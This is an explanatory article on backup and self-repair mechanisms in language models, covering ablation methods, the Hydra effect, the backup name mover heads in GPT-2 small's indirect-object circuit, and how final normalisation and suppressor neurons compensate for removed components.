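# Backup and redundant mechanisms in language models: finding them with graded prompts, ablation and path analysis

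## What a backup mechanism is and how it differs from other redundancy

A backup mechanism in a language model is a part of the network that contributes little to a behaviour while another part produces it, but contributes more when that other part is weak or missing. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its output, found such backups while testing their own explanations. When they disabled the parts that seemed responsible for an answer, the model still gave almost the same answer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) reported an early and still much-studied case in GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. Later researchers call this kind of compensation the Hydra effect or self-repair.

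These findings complicate the usual test of whether a part of a network matters, which is to remove one part at a time and see what changes. If the network has two routes to the same answer, this test can miss both.

### From tokens to a logit margin

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a score, the logit, to every token that might come next. A standard function, the softmax, then converts the logits into probabilities. In between lie the layers. At each token's position the model carries a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as a representation of that token alone. Every layer holds a set of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network of neurons that works on one position at a time. None of them overwrites the residual stream. Each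 adds its output to what is already there, which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write as

z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where z(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is the output of that layer's attention heads taken together, and m(l) is the output of its MLP. After the last layer the model rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits. Multiplication by a matrix preserves sums, so the logits too are a sum with one contribution per component, apart from the rescaling. Without this additivity nobody could say how much a given head contributed to a given answer.

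Most experiments track the logit margin, which is the logit (score) of the right answer minus the logit of a specific wrong one. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses the prompt "The manager", where the margin is the logit of "is", which agrees with the subject, minus the logit of "are". A margin of m makes the right answer e^m times as probable as the wrong one. The two are equally probable at a margin of 0, and the right answer is about seven times as probable at 2 and about twenty times as probable at 3.

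A component is anything an investigator can intervene on, such as a head, an MLP layer, a neuron or a feature. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a separate network (a sparse autoencoder, or a transcoder, which imitates an MLP) to represent the model's activity using a large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. These units are called features, and many of them respond to one recognisable thing. A circuit is a set of components and connections that somebody claims carries out a behaviour.

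*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) looks for circuits using attribution graphs, which map how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer on one prompt. The method prunes each graph to the parts that most influence the output. The default settings typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and reduce the behaviour explained by about a fifth. The researchers then perturb features in the model itself to check the graph. But a component that contributes nothing on that prompt has no influence on the output, so a graph can describe the intact model accurately and still omit a backup.

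### Ablation, direct effect and total effect

Ablating a component means replacing its output with zero, its average over many texts, or its value on another prompt. The investigator then runs the rest of the model and measures the margin. The change in the margin is the component's total effect. Its direct effect is only what its own output adds to the answer's logit when every other component is held at its value from the intact run.

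McGrath and colleagues ablated single layers in a seven-billion-parameter model of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for factual knowledge. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of the ablation was smaller than the layer's direct effect, because later layers changed their output and made up for much of the loss. Without this compensation, one would expect the total effect to be larger, since an ablation removes the component's own contribution and may also disrupt later components that depend on it.

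*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures this gap. Self-repair is the change in the correct token's logit when a head is ablated, minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then later components have made up the other 0.3, which is −0.2 − (−0.5). For individual heads on ordinary text, the amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token. It sometimes exceeded the head's original direct effect, so the model did better without the head on those tokens.

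Self-repair is broader than backup. The 0.3 may come from a later head that now adds more, in which case that head is a backup. It may also come from an MLP that had been suppressing the answer and now suppresses it less, or from the final rescaling, which can amplify whatever remains. Measured self-repair is therefore a reason to look for a backup, but it does not prove that one exists.

### Additive paths, saturating paths and dormant backups

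In this example, two pathways, A and B, both favour the right answer, and nothing else contributes to the margin. The numbers below are invented, but a network could contain the arrangement in each row.

| Arrangement | Margin with both present | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive paths | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Saturating paths | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Dormant backup | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 0 |

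When the paths are additive, A contributes 2 to the margin and B contributes 1, whatever the other does. Ablating one path at a time then correctly shows that A matters twice as much as B and that the two losses add up to the whole margin. The table records margins, which helps because the model still chooses the right token after either ablation. An investigator who counted only correct answers might therefore report redundancy, even though each path contributes separately.

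With saturating paths, either one alone gives the full margin of 2. This requires a nonlinearity between the paths and the logits, because contributions made directly to the logits would add up. Mueller describes two neurons that both drive a third. Either is enough to bring the third neuron near its ceiling, so the other adds almost nothing. Ablating A or B alone therefore causes no loss, and an investigator who runs only single ablations wrongly concludes that neither contributes to the behaviour. The error would be obvious in a toy model with two parts, because something has to produce the margin, but a real model has hundreds or thousands of other components that could appear to be responsible.

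With a dormant backup, A contributes 2 and B contributes nothing unless A is removed, when B contributes 1.6. A is the primary pathway because it carries the behaviour in the intact model on ordinary prompts. Yet ablating A alone reduces the output by only 0.4, and ablating B alone has no effect, so A looks minor and B looks irrelevant. Investigators usually keep only the components whose effect passes some threshold, and a threshold of 0.5 would lead them to discard both pathways.

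Mueller borrows a standard example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks strike together, and either would have broken the bottle, the breaking is overdetermined and doesn't depend on either throw alone. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's, which would have broken the bottle a moment later. Saturating paths correspond to overdetermination and dormant backups to preemption. Mueller adds that with preemption, a simple ablation will at least reveal the first cause. But it does so only to the extent that the backup fails to compensate. In the table, ablating A has a visible effect because B restores 1.6 rather than the full 2. If B had restored everything, ablating A would have changed nothing, as in overdetermination.

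Removing both components together can reveal redundancy that removing each one alone hides. For additive paths, the joint loss is 3, the sum of the separate losses. For saturating paths, the joint loss is 2 while the separate losses sum to 0, and for the dormant backup it is 2 while they sum to 0.4. B's conditional ablation effect is the further loss from removing B after A has been removed. In the additive case it is 1, the same as in the intact model, but it rises from 0 to 2 in the saturating case and from 0 to 1.6 in the dormant case. Single ablations could not have shown this, because effects of 0.4 for A and 0 for B would also appear if A were a minor contributor, B were irrelevant, and the rest of the margin came from somewhere else.

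Joint removal, however, cannot always distinguish saturation from a dormant backup, because the bottom two rows of the table would be identical if B compensated completely for the loss of A. An investigator has to record B's output before and after removing A, as well as the margin. A dormant backup changes its output when A is removed, while a saturating partner does not. Information in these models flows only forward through the layers, so a dormant backup must be downstream of A, whereas saturating partners can be in the same layer.

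Real backups fit the table only roughly. In GPT-2 small, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the documented backup heads together already add 0.57 to the margin in the intact model, and 1.68 after the primary heads are removed. Dormancy is therefore a matter of degree, and a component counts as a backup because its contribution grows when the primary component is removed.

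Testing every combination of components is impractical. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and there are far more combinations in larger models or with finer components. Dormant backups are easier to find, as Mueller points out, because an investigator can remove a known primary pathway and then test the remaining components one by one. An investigator looking for saturating paths has no such starting point.

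How often each arrangement occurs is less certain. Mueller (2024) judged that several causes of one effect in a neural network will usually be additive, and that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has since reported connections in GPT-2 small that fit the saturating pattern, which it calls OR gates. Not every circuit has a detectable backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) located circuits for animacy, the distinction between living and non-living things, in four models. The researchers deleted from each model the smallest circuit that had reproduced at least 85 per cent of the behaviour on their measure, then ran the same search on what was left and recovered almost nothing in any of the four. The search would have missed a backup spread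 thinly over a great many connections, and might have missed one that only a different set of prompts brings out, but it should have found a strong and compact replacement.

### Recruitment by ablation and recruitment by prompt

A backup is ablation-recruited if it takes over when an investigator ablates the primary pathway. It is prompt-recruited if it produces the answer in an unmodified network, on a prompt where the primary pathway works badly, perhaps because the wording is unusual or the gap between the clue and the answer is long.

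A component B that compensates when A is ablated may not compensate when a difficult prompt weakens A. An ablation removes A's output but leaves the rest of the prompt's processing intact up to that point, including whatever information B depends on. A difficult prompt may weaken A by supplying poor information, and if B draws on the same information, the two will fail together. The ablation may also replace A's output with a value that no prompt would produce. McGrath and colleagues remark that the Hydra effect looks like a waste of parameters, because it protects a model against a kind of damage that it never meets in use. The parameters would not be wasted if difficult prompts recruited the same backups. That is a reason to test whether they do, but it is not evidence that they do.

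Gong and colleagues partly approximated a weak primary pathway by gradually scaling down the primary heads' output on ordinary prompts. The backup heads' output grew by about 4 per cent when a quarter of the primary output was removed and by 15 per cent when all of it was removed, with steady growth in between. Recruitment in this circuit does not need a total failure of the primary heads, although in this experiment an investigator still had to weaken them.

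*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to pick the right one of two names on two kinds of prompt that should make it fail, according to the published account of its algorithm. The circuit kept working, and most of its heads behaved almost exactly as they do on ordinary prompts, even though the full model's performance dropped. A prompt that should defeat the primary pathway in theory may therefore leave it working, and a low margin in the full model doesn't prove that the primary pathway has weakened.

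A prompt can clearly switch a model from one route to another, at least where training has built in the switch. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) trained models on a task in which a single cue token at the start determined whether the model had to copy the right answer from earlier in the prompt or recall it from a memorised table. In the six models that had learnt separate routes, a circuit found under one cue transferred almost perfectly to new prompts with the same cue, and less well to prompts with the other. Standard methods can evidently detect such a change of route. However, neither route is a backup for the other, because the cue decides which answer is correct.

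Claiming that difficult prompts recruit a backup mechanism therefore requires separate measurements on unmodified difficult prompts. These measurements must show that the primary pathway contributes less on difficult prompts than on easy ones, and that ablating the supposed backup harms performance more.

### What goes wrong when a circuit leaves out its backups

Suppose an investigator studying the dormant arrangement publishes a circuit containing only A. Run by itself, the circuit gives a margin of 2, the same as the whole model, so by that standard it is faithful. If the investigator then removes A, the circuit's margin falls to 0, but the model's falls only to 1.6, which still gives odds of about five to one for the right answer. The circuit therefore lacks completeness, the property of responding to a removal as the whole model does. On the GPT-2 small names task, Gong and colleagues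 removed the primary heads from both the full model and the circuit and compared how far the margin fell in each. The two falls differed by 0.47 for a circuit without backups, and by 0.24 after they added eight heads their search had found. Someone who deletes A to make the model forget a fact or stop doing something will find most of the behaviour still in place. Mueller suggests, as a question rather than a result, that missed causes of this kind may partly explain why the components ablation marks as most important are often not the best places to edit. Measuring the intact model more carefully will not always help. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look the same there as a component that does nothing.

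## Learning from the best-documented case: backup name movers in GPT-2 small

Researchers testing a method for finding backups usually turn to the names task in GPT-2 small, because *Interpretability in the Wild* had already listed backup heads for it. In that study, Kevin Wang and four colleagues traced how the model picks the correct name from two. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call the resulting circuit the most studied in any language model, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) still uses it as a reference case.

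### The task and the main route

The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". John is the subject and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives something, so the researchers called the task indirect object identification (IOI). They filled 15 sentence templates with common places, objects and names from a list of 100, and put the two names in either order. Over 100,000 prompts, the margin between the right name and the repeated one averaged 3.56, and the model scored the right name higher in 99.3 per cent of cases.

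A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding any that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. The researchers worked backwards from the logits and found 26 attention heads that together implement roughly this procedure. At each position, a head forms a query, compares it with a key at every earlier position to set how much attention each one gets, and copies information from the positions it attends to. Heads are numbered by layer and then by place within the layer, both starting at 0, so head 9.6 is in the tenth of the model's twelve layers.

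The route begins at the second "John", where duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and detect that the name has occurred before. Induction heads detect the repetition indirectly. Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it, "went", and the induction heads match the second "John" to that copy. Both duplicate-token and induction heads pass on a signal about the position of the first "John". Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it changes the queries of three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, so that they attend less to "John". The name movers attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

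To test the middle of this route, the researchers replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts. The resulting margin was close to

2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 if the signal about the repeated name's position is correct and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1, 0 or −1 if the signal about the name's identity is correct, uninformative or reversed. With both signals reversed the measured margin was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

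The evidence that the name movers copy names is also good. When the researchers passed a name's representation through the weights that determine what a name mover writes, the name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classified all three as name-copying heads from their weights alone. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower the logit of the name they attend to. The researchers called them negative name movers and speculated that they limit the model's loss when its prediction is wrong.

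### How the backups came to light

The researchers had found the name movers using path patching. They took one head's output from a prompt containing three unrelated names and inserted it into the run on the original prompt. They held every other head at its original output, so the change could reach the logits only directly or through MLPs. Only a few late heads had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply reduced the margin, while patching the two negative name movers increased it.

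Every main class in the circuit contained several heads doing similar work, so this search might have missed other name movers. To check, the researchers ablated all three known name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages over three-name prompts built from the same template. These averages preserve the sentence's grammar but carry no information about which name is correct. The margin fell by only 5 per cent, though it should have collapsed if those three heads alone moved the name to the output.

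A result like this can also come from a faulty ablation. The companion post *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object* describes an earlier version of the project in which the researchers averaged over ordinary IOI prompts. Those prompts always repeat a name, so the averages still contained the information that some name was repeated, and ablating the heads that detect repetition seemed to do little harm. The researchers fixed this by switching to three-name prompts.

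The researchers identified the backup heads by repeating the path patching in the damaged model. Several heads that had previously added a little to the margin were now its main contributors. The negative name movers subtracted less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, now added to the margin. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes part of this change to these heads' tendency to push down names that earlier heads have promoted. From the heads that now helped, the researchers kept eight that belonged to no other class and had an effect above 2 per cent, and named them the backup name movers. They describe this selection as arbitrary.

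### A mixed group of eight heads

Four of the eight (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like ordinary name movers in the intact model. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the subject and mostly promotes the wrong name. The paper describes 9.7 in one place as copying the subject and in another as attending to the subject and writing negatively. Calling a head a "backup name mover" therefore means that its contribution rose after an ablation, not that all eight do the same job in the same way.

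The architecture also prevents two of them, 9.0 and 9.7, from being full backups. A dormant backup must be downstream of the component it replaces, but these two heads are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, so ablating the name movers cannot change what 9.0 and 9.7 write. Their effect on the logits can still grow through later MLPs or the final rescaling. The four backups in layer 10 can respond to the loss of 9.6 and 9.9, and the two in layer 11 can respond to the loss of all three name movers.

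The list of eight is also incomplete. Gong and colleagues looked for weak name-copying heads using only measurements of the intact model, and found five. Three were on the original list, and the other two, 11.1 and 11.6, were new. Evidence from ablation also suggested that these two act as backups.

*Interpretability in the Wild* found that most of the name movers, negative name movers and backups also affect next-token prediction outside the names task, on sequences of random tokens repeated once. A head that looks redundant on the names task may therefore be useful elsewhere. The researchers thought it unlikely that training would produce perfectly redundant parts, and more likely that redundancy appears when one studies only a narrow part of the model's behavior.

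### The hand-off in numbers

In 2026 Gong and colleagues set the outputs of the three name movers to zero and measured how much each group of heads contributed directly to the margin before and after. They used 96 prompts from a single template for each of four random seeds. The "everything else" row below is calculated by subtraction, and rounding affects some of the sums.

| Source of the margin | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
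|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Everything else | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Total margin | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The margin fell by 11 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the original study. The two teams used different prompts and kinds of ablation, so their figures need not match. In both cases the loss is far smaller than you would expect from the name movers' direct contribution of 2.52.

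The backups provided only about half of the compensation. Their contribution rose by 1.11, while the combined contribution of the other 133 heads rose by slightly more, changing from lowering the margin to raising it. Those 133 include the negative name movers, and the original study's results suggest that they account for some of the change, although the published total does not separate them out. It is therefore misleading to say that eight dormant heads take over from three active ones.

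A backup head can be partly active before any ablation. Head 10.6 already gave 0.29 of its attention to the right name, but added only 0.07 to the margin. After the ablation it added 0.21. Across the whole group of backup heads, the size of the outputs grew by only 15 per cent while their contribution to the margin tripled. Most of the increase must therefore have come from outputs that favoured the right name more, or from the final rescaling.

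Joint ablation gives further evidence that the two groups depend on each other:

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate losses | Loss when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times the damage predicted from their individual effects, while random sets of the same size showed no comparable excess. The same figures give the backups' conditional ablation effect: removing the backups lowers the margin by 0.30 while the name movers are present, and by 1.02 once the name movers are gone. With all eleven heads removed, the margin is still about 1.27 and accuracy on the task is still 71 per cent. Some of the model's ability to choose the right name must therefore lie outside both groups, or move outside them after the ablation.

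### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Finding the backups also changed how the researchers judged their own circuit. They defined F(C) as the average margin with every head outside a circuit C ablated, and F(M) as the margin of the full model M. They then set three criteria.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform about as well as the model, so that |F(M) − F(C)| is small. The difference was 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so it reproduced 87 per cent of the model's margin. A naive circuit that left out the backups, the negative name movers and a few minor heads had a difference of only 0.1, so leaving out the backups looks harmless if faithfulness is the only test.

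This measure can also make a circuit look faithful when its margin is too high on some prompts and too low on others, because F averages over prompts before the subtraction. A commenter on *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object* credits this objection to one of the paper's peer reviewers. Another comment there reports testing the circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method that replaces whatever the proposed explanation treats as irrelevant with activity from other inputs. The circuit recovered about 50 per cent of the original margin, and 22 per cent when the commenter specified its connections more tightly.

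The researchers turned completeness into a formula. For every set of heads K within C, the incompleteness score

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

should be small, where C \ K means the circuit without K and M \ K the model without K. Backups make this criterion necessary. The naive circuit is faithful, but its score is large when K is the set of name movers, because the model still has its backups and the circuit does not.

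A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so no one can test every K. The researchers tried random sets, then whole classes of heads, and then sets built up one head at a time to maximise the score. The full circuit did well on the random sets and whole classes, which were enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete. But the third method found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original margin, and here the full circuit did no better than the naive one. One such set combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Adding the backups therefore fixed one known gap in the explanation but left others that the researchers could not interpret. In a narrower test that removed only the name movers, Gong and colleagues found that the documented backups reduced the mismatch between circuit and model from 0.47 to 0.30.

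Minimality guards against the opposite mistake of including heads that do nothing. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads such that removing v makes a difference once K has gone:

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

should be large for that K.

The published minimality results also show compensation inside the circuit itself. With 9.9 and 10.0 already ablated, the circuit had a margin of 1.91. Ablating the last name mover, 9.6, raised it to 2.11, presumably because the remaining heads more than made up for the loss. The researchers then removed backups one after another:

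| Backup removed next | Circuit's margin afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10.10 | 1.88 |
| 10.6 | 1.65 |
| 10.2 | 1.49 |
| 10.1 | 1.37 |
| 11.2 | 0.95 |
| 9.7 | 0.81 |

Removing 11.2, the head that mostly promotes the wrong name in the intact model, caused the largest single fall, 0.42. A head's behaviour in the intact model can therefore be a poor guide to its role after an ablation. But 11.2 is not necessarily the most important backup, because the size of each change depends on the order of removal. The two remaining backups, 9.0 and 11.9, only just passed the researchers' tests as necessary parts of the circuit. Each changed the margin by 0.04, about 1 per cent of the model's original margin.

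### One small model and one easy task

The case comes from a single small model. A preliminary analysis of the larger GPT-2 medium also found a few heads that directly influence the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) later reproduced the main steps of the circuit in GPT-2 medium, including one active negative head. This result supports the account of the primary pathway more than the account of the backups. According to Gong and colleagues, documented labels for backup heads exist only for this task in GPT-2 small, so their tests on other models had to rely on different evidence.

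The task is also unusually convenient. The researchers chose it because it has a clear rule and prompts that are easy to generate, and they call their approach "streetlight interpretability" because it favours behaviours that are easy to explain. Even within the templates, the model's margin varied, with a standard deviation of about 40 per cent, and the researchers suspected that different templates use slightly different circuits. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI* describes running the model on all nine million prompts the templates can produce with the names in one of the two orders. The model failed for some names, including Lisa.

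This variation matters because the reported contributions of the backups are averages. An average of 0.57 in the intact model could mean that the eight heads add about that much on every prompt, or that they add very little on most prompts and a great deal on a few where the name movers are weak. The second pattern would be evidence that difficult prompts activate the backups. The researchers identified all eight heads by ablation, on prompts that the intact model nearly always gets right. They also wrote harder prompts that repeat the right name, but they reported no search for backups on those.

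## Knowing why a model compensates for a missing component

The backup name movers accounted for only about half of the compensation in GPT-2 small, so a model can partly make up for a missing component without a spare copy of it.

A model can compensate for a missing component without any part of the network detecting the damage. Every later component computes its output from the residual stream, so deleting an earlier head's output changes what the later components receive and how they respond. Developers do not train language models on ablations, so these responses must come from mechanisms learned on intact runs. It is less obvious why the responses so often bring the answer's score back up, since a damaged input might be expected to lower it further.

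### The Hydra effect, layer by layer

McGrath and colleagues studied factual recall with prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball). They tracked the logit of the intact model's top-ranked token, relative to the average logit over the vocabulary. To calculate a layer's direct effect on this logit, they multiplied the layer's output by the model's final matrix, keeping the final rescaling at its intact value. They then ablated the layer by replacing its output with its outputs on 15 other prompts, and measured every later layer's direct effect again. The compensation is the total change in the later layers' direct effects. If a layer had added 2 to the logit, and ablating it made the later layers add 1.4 more in total, they would have compensated for 70 per cent of the loss.

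That is about the size of the compensation in the middle layers, where it was strongest. In the researchers' examples, removing one attention layer made a later one, layer 20, contribute much more, while the other attention layers barely changed. Late MLPs, which often lower the logit of the top token (the researchers call this erasure), also lowered it less after the attention layer promoting that token was removed.

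The balance between these two responses depends on depth. Changes in later attention layers matter more when the ablated layer is early. By layer 23 of 32, almost all the compensation comes from MLPs that erase less. Compensation also followed the lost direct effect most closely at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92 per cent of the variance across prompts. So the most regular compensation in the study involved hardly any takeover by another attention layer, even though the name "Hydra" refers to that kind of takeover.

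A toy model in the same paper separates the two responses. Let the output be

y = x + f(x, u)

where x normally equals the input u, and f is a later component. Under erasure, f = −x, so the output is always 0. Under self-repair in the toy model's narrower sense, f is 0 while x = u and becomes u when x takes any other value, so the output is always u. Setting x to 0 changes nothing in either case, and a single ablation cannot tell them apart. But only in the second case does the output contain the answer, and there f has taken it from the input without going through x.

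### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole layer is a drastic change, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text, so Rushing and Nanda removed one head at a time on The Pile, the dataset used to train the open Pythia models. They removed each head by replacing its output with its output on unrelated text. They used a million tokens for Pythia-1B, and also tested smaller Pythia models, GPT-2 small and medium, and Llama-7B. A head usually has a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so for each head they averaged over the 2 per cent of tokens where that effect was largest.

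Many late heads in all three families showed self-repair, but it was usually partial. Rushing and Nanda reject simple rules such as a fixed 70 per cent repair for late heads. They had suspected that the earlier results were noisy because those experiments ablated whole layers, but ablating single heads also gave noisy results. Head 20.14 in Pythia-410M sometimes had a large direct effect, but this effect had no clear relation to how much the logit changed when they removed the head.

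Pythia's layers run attention and the MLP in parallel, so only the final normalisation and a fixed matrix come after a last-layer head. These heads still showed self-repair, which left the normalisation as the only candidate explanation.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the length of the vector. Ablating a head changes that scale to S′. For a last-layer head in a model like Pythia, Rushing and Nanda derive the change in the correct token's logit as

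Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

where "logit" is the original logit and ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If the scale shrinks, S/S′ is greater than 1 and the first term amplifies whatever the other components have already written.

The scale tends to shrink because components that promote the same token write in similar directions. Removing one shortens the vector, and a replacement from unrelated text seldom points the same way. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the scale shrank 91 per cent of the time when the head's output was replaced with output from other text, 99 per cent of the time with an average output, and every time with zeros. Zeroing a head could even raise the correct logit when the head had been contributing positively to it.

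Suppose the correct token has a logit of 12 and its rival 10. The head adds 0.5 to the correct token and nothing to the rival, and ablating it gives S/S′ = 1.02. These numbers are invented, but a ratio of this size is realistic. The correct logit changes by

0.02 × 12 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.27

instead of −0.5. Rescaling has repaired 0.23, nearly half of what the head contributed. But it has also raised the rival from 10 to 10.2. The margin, originally 2, would have dropped to 1.5 without rescaling and now drops to 1.53. Almost half the loss has disappeared from the logit, while the margin has recovered only 0.03.

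Rushing and Nanda estimate that, averaged across many layers, rescaling makes up around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect. They call the figure directional because they had to clip each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 before averaging. They add that it may partly reflect the 30 per cent of tokens on which rescaling exceeds the head's entire direct effect. They also measured the correct token's logit, so the figure does not apply to experiments that measure the difference between two close candidates' logits. Investigators can remove the rescaling effect by holding the normalisation fixed.

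### Suppressors with less to suppress

Erasure also produces self-repair indirectly. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The head's direct effect was 1, and the 0.7 difference counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

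They traced part of the repair to neurons in the final MLP. After they ablated a head in Pythia-160M, the neuron that repaired most on a given token had usually been lowering the correct logit and now lowered it less (anti-erasure), even though the MLP as a whole was raising it. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the top neuron compensated for at least 10 per cent of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But these neurons are not dedicated to repair, since in the Pythia-160M experiment no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16 per cent of the tokens. Perhaps 40 per cent of the layer's neurons also changed by small amounts that partly cancelled out. They gave no overall share for anti-erasure, because slight changes in the experimental setup could easily have changed the figure.

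*Copy Suppression* explains the same effect in attention head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again, because it has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers that token's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". The researchers checked both steps in the weights. For 85 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. When they deleted everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 77 per cent of its effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text.

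On the names task, the name movers predict a name already in the prompt, so head 10.7 suppresses it. Without the name movers, that prediction is weaker and head 10.7 suppresses it less. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39 per cent of the self-repair by later components to head 10.7 and the other negative head, 11.10. This weaker suppression probably explains much of the increase that Gong and colleagues found outside the eight backups, although the two experiments used different prompts and ablations.

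The two negative heads also compensate for each other. Once 10.7 has suppressed a token, 11.10 suppresses it less, so ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress it more. This increase is also self-repair, and it lowers the logit of the token the name movers support.

### Fixed opposition or a switch

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) generalize this idea in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the compensating components already oppose the main signal in the intact model, and that ablation only lifts this opposition. Rushing and Nanda had thought a single explanation unlikely.

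The researchers asked four instruction-tuned models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, to judge short statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the effect on the verdict. Every statement had a partner with the opposite truth value, so the researchers could set these core neurons to their normal value (λ = 1), a neutral midpoint (λ = 0), their value on the partner (λ = −1), or anything in between. At each setting, they measured how much a later unit contributed to the correct verdict.

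A unit that switches on when the core fails should stay flat as λ falls and then rise past some threshold. Most units instead followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Of 81 units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning the units contributed more as the core's signal weakened. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the contributions at two settings in between, with R² values of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Slopes tended to be steeper for units whose input weights more closely matched what the core writes, as one would expect from fixed wiring. On the names task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads within reach of the intervention fitted a line, all with negative slopes.

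This is good evidence against a switch, and it agrees with the steady growth that Gong and colleagues saw as they scaled down the name movers. But it does not show that every compensator is passive, because a head that copies the right name more strongly as the name movers write less would also have a negative slope.

The intercept, "own", is more informative here because it measures what the unit contributes when the core carries no information about truth. A unit that merely opposes the core should contribute about nothing at that point, and a positive intercept would suggest that the unit has another source of the answer. By this test, the main example in Llama is not a backup. Its intercept is −0.015, so the neuron works slightly against the right verdict when the core is neutral, and it starts to help only when the core has moved about halfway from neutral towards the wrong answer. Several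 weaker Llama units have positive intercepts, but only of a few thousandths of a logit.

Ahmad and colleagues also found that rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the change in the units they audited. This is compatible with the 30 per cent from ordinary text, because they measured a margin and moved the core towards its opposite value, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream as deletion tends to. They chose units whose output weights favoured or suppressed words such as "true", "lie" and "wrong", so the ratio of 52 negative slopes to 16 positive ones may not hold for other units.

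### When the compensation is a second route

The measured shares come from different models, texts and baselines, so they cannot be added together:

| Source of compensation | What changes after the ablation | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| Final rescaling | Surviving logits grow | About 30% of a head's direct effect, after clipping |
| Anti-erasure neurons | They subtract less | Top neuron: at least 10% of the direct effect in over 40% of cases, for one Llama-7B head |
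| Copy suppression | Two negative heads suppress less | 39% of later components' self-repair on the names task |
| Backup name movers | They copy the right name more | About half the compensation on the names task |

Only the last row, the backup circuit, describes a second route to the answer. A backup circuit has to get the answer from the prompt along a path that does not pass through the ablated component. Rescaling multiplies what other components still supply, and a suppressor that stops suppressing adds nothing of its own, so neither would recover the right token if no other component identified it.

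The backup name movers fit this description. *Copy Suppression* compared them with the negative heads, using the weights that connect both groups to the name movers. When the name movers write a name, the negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit, whereas the backup heads attend to it less. Without the name movers, the backup heads attend to the name more and copy it from the prompt. So the backup heads receive both a signal from the name movers that holds them back and the information in the prompt that lets them choose the right name.

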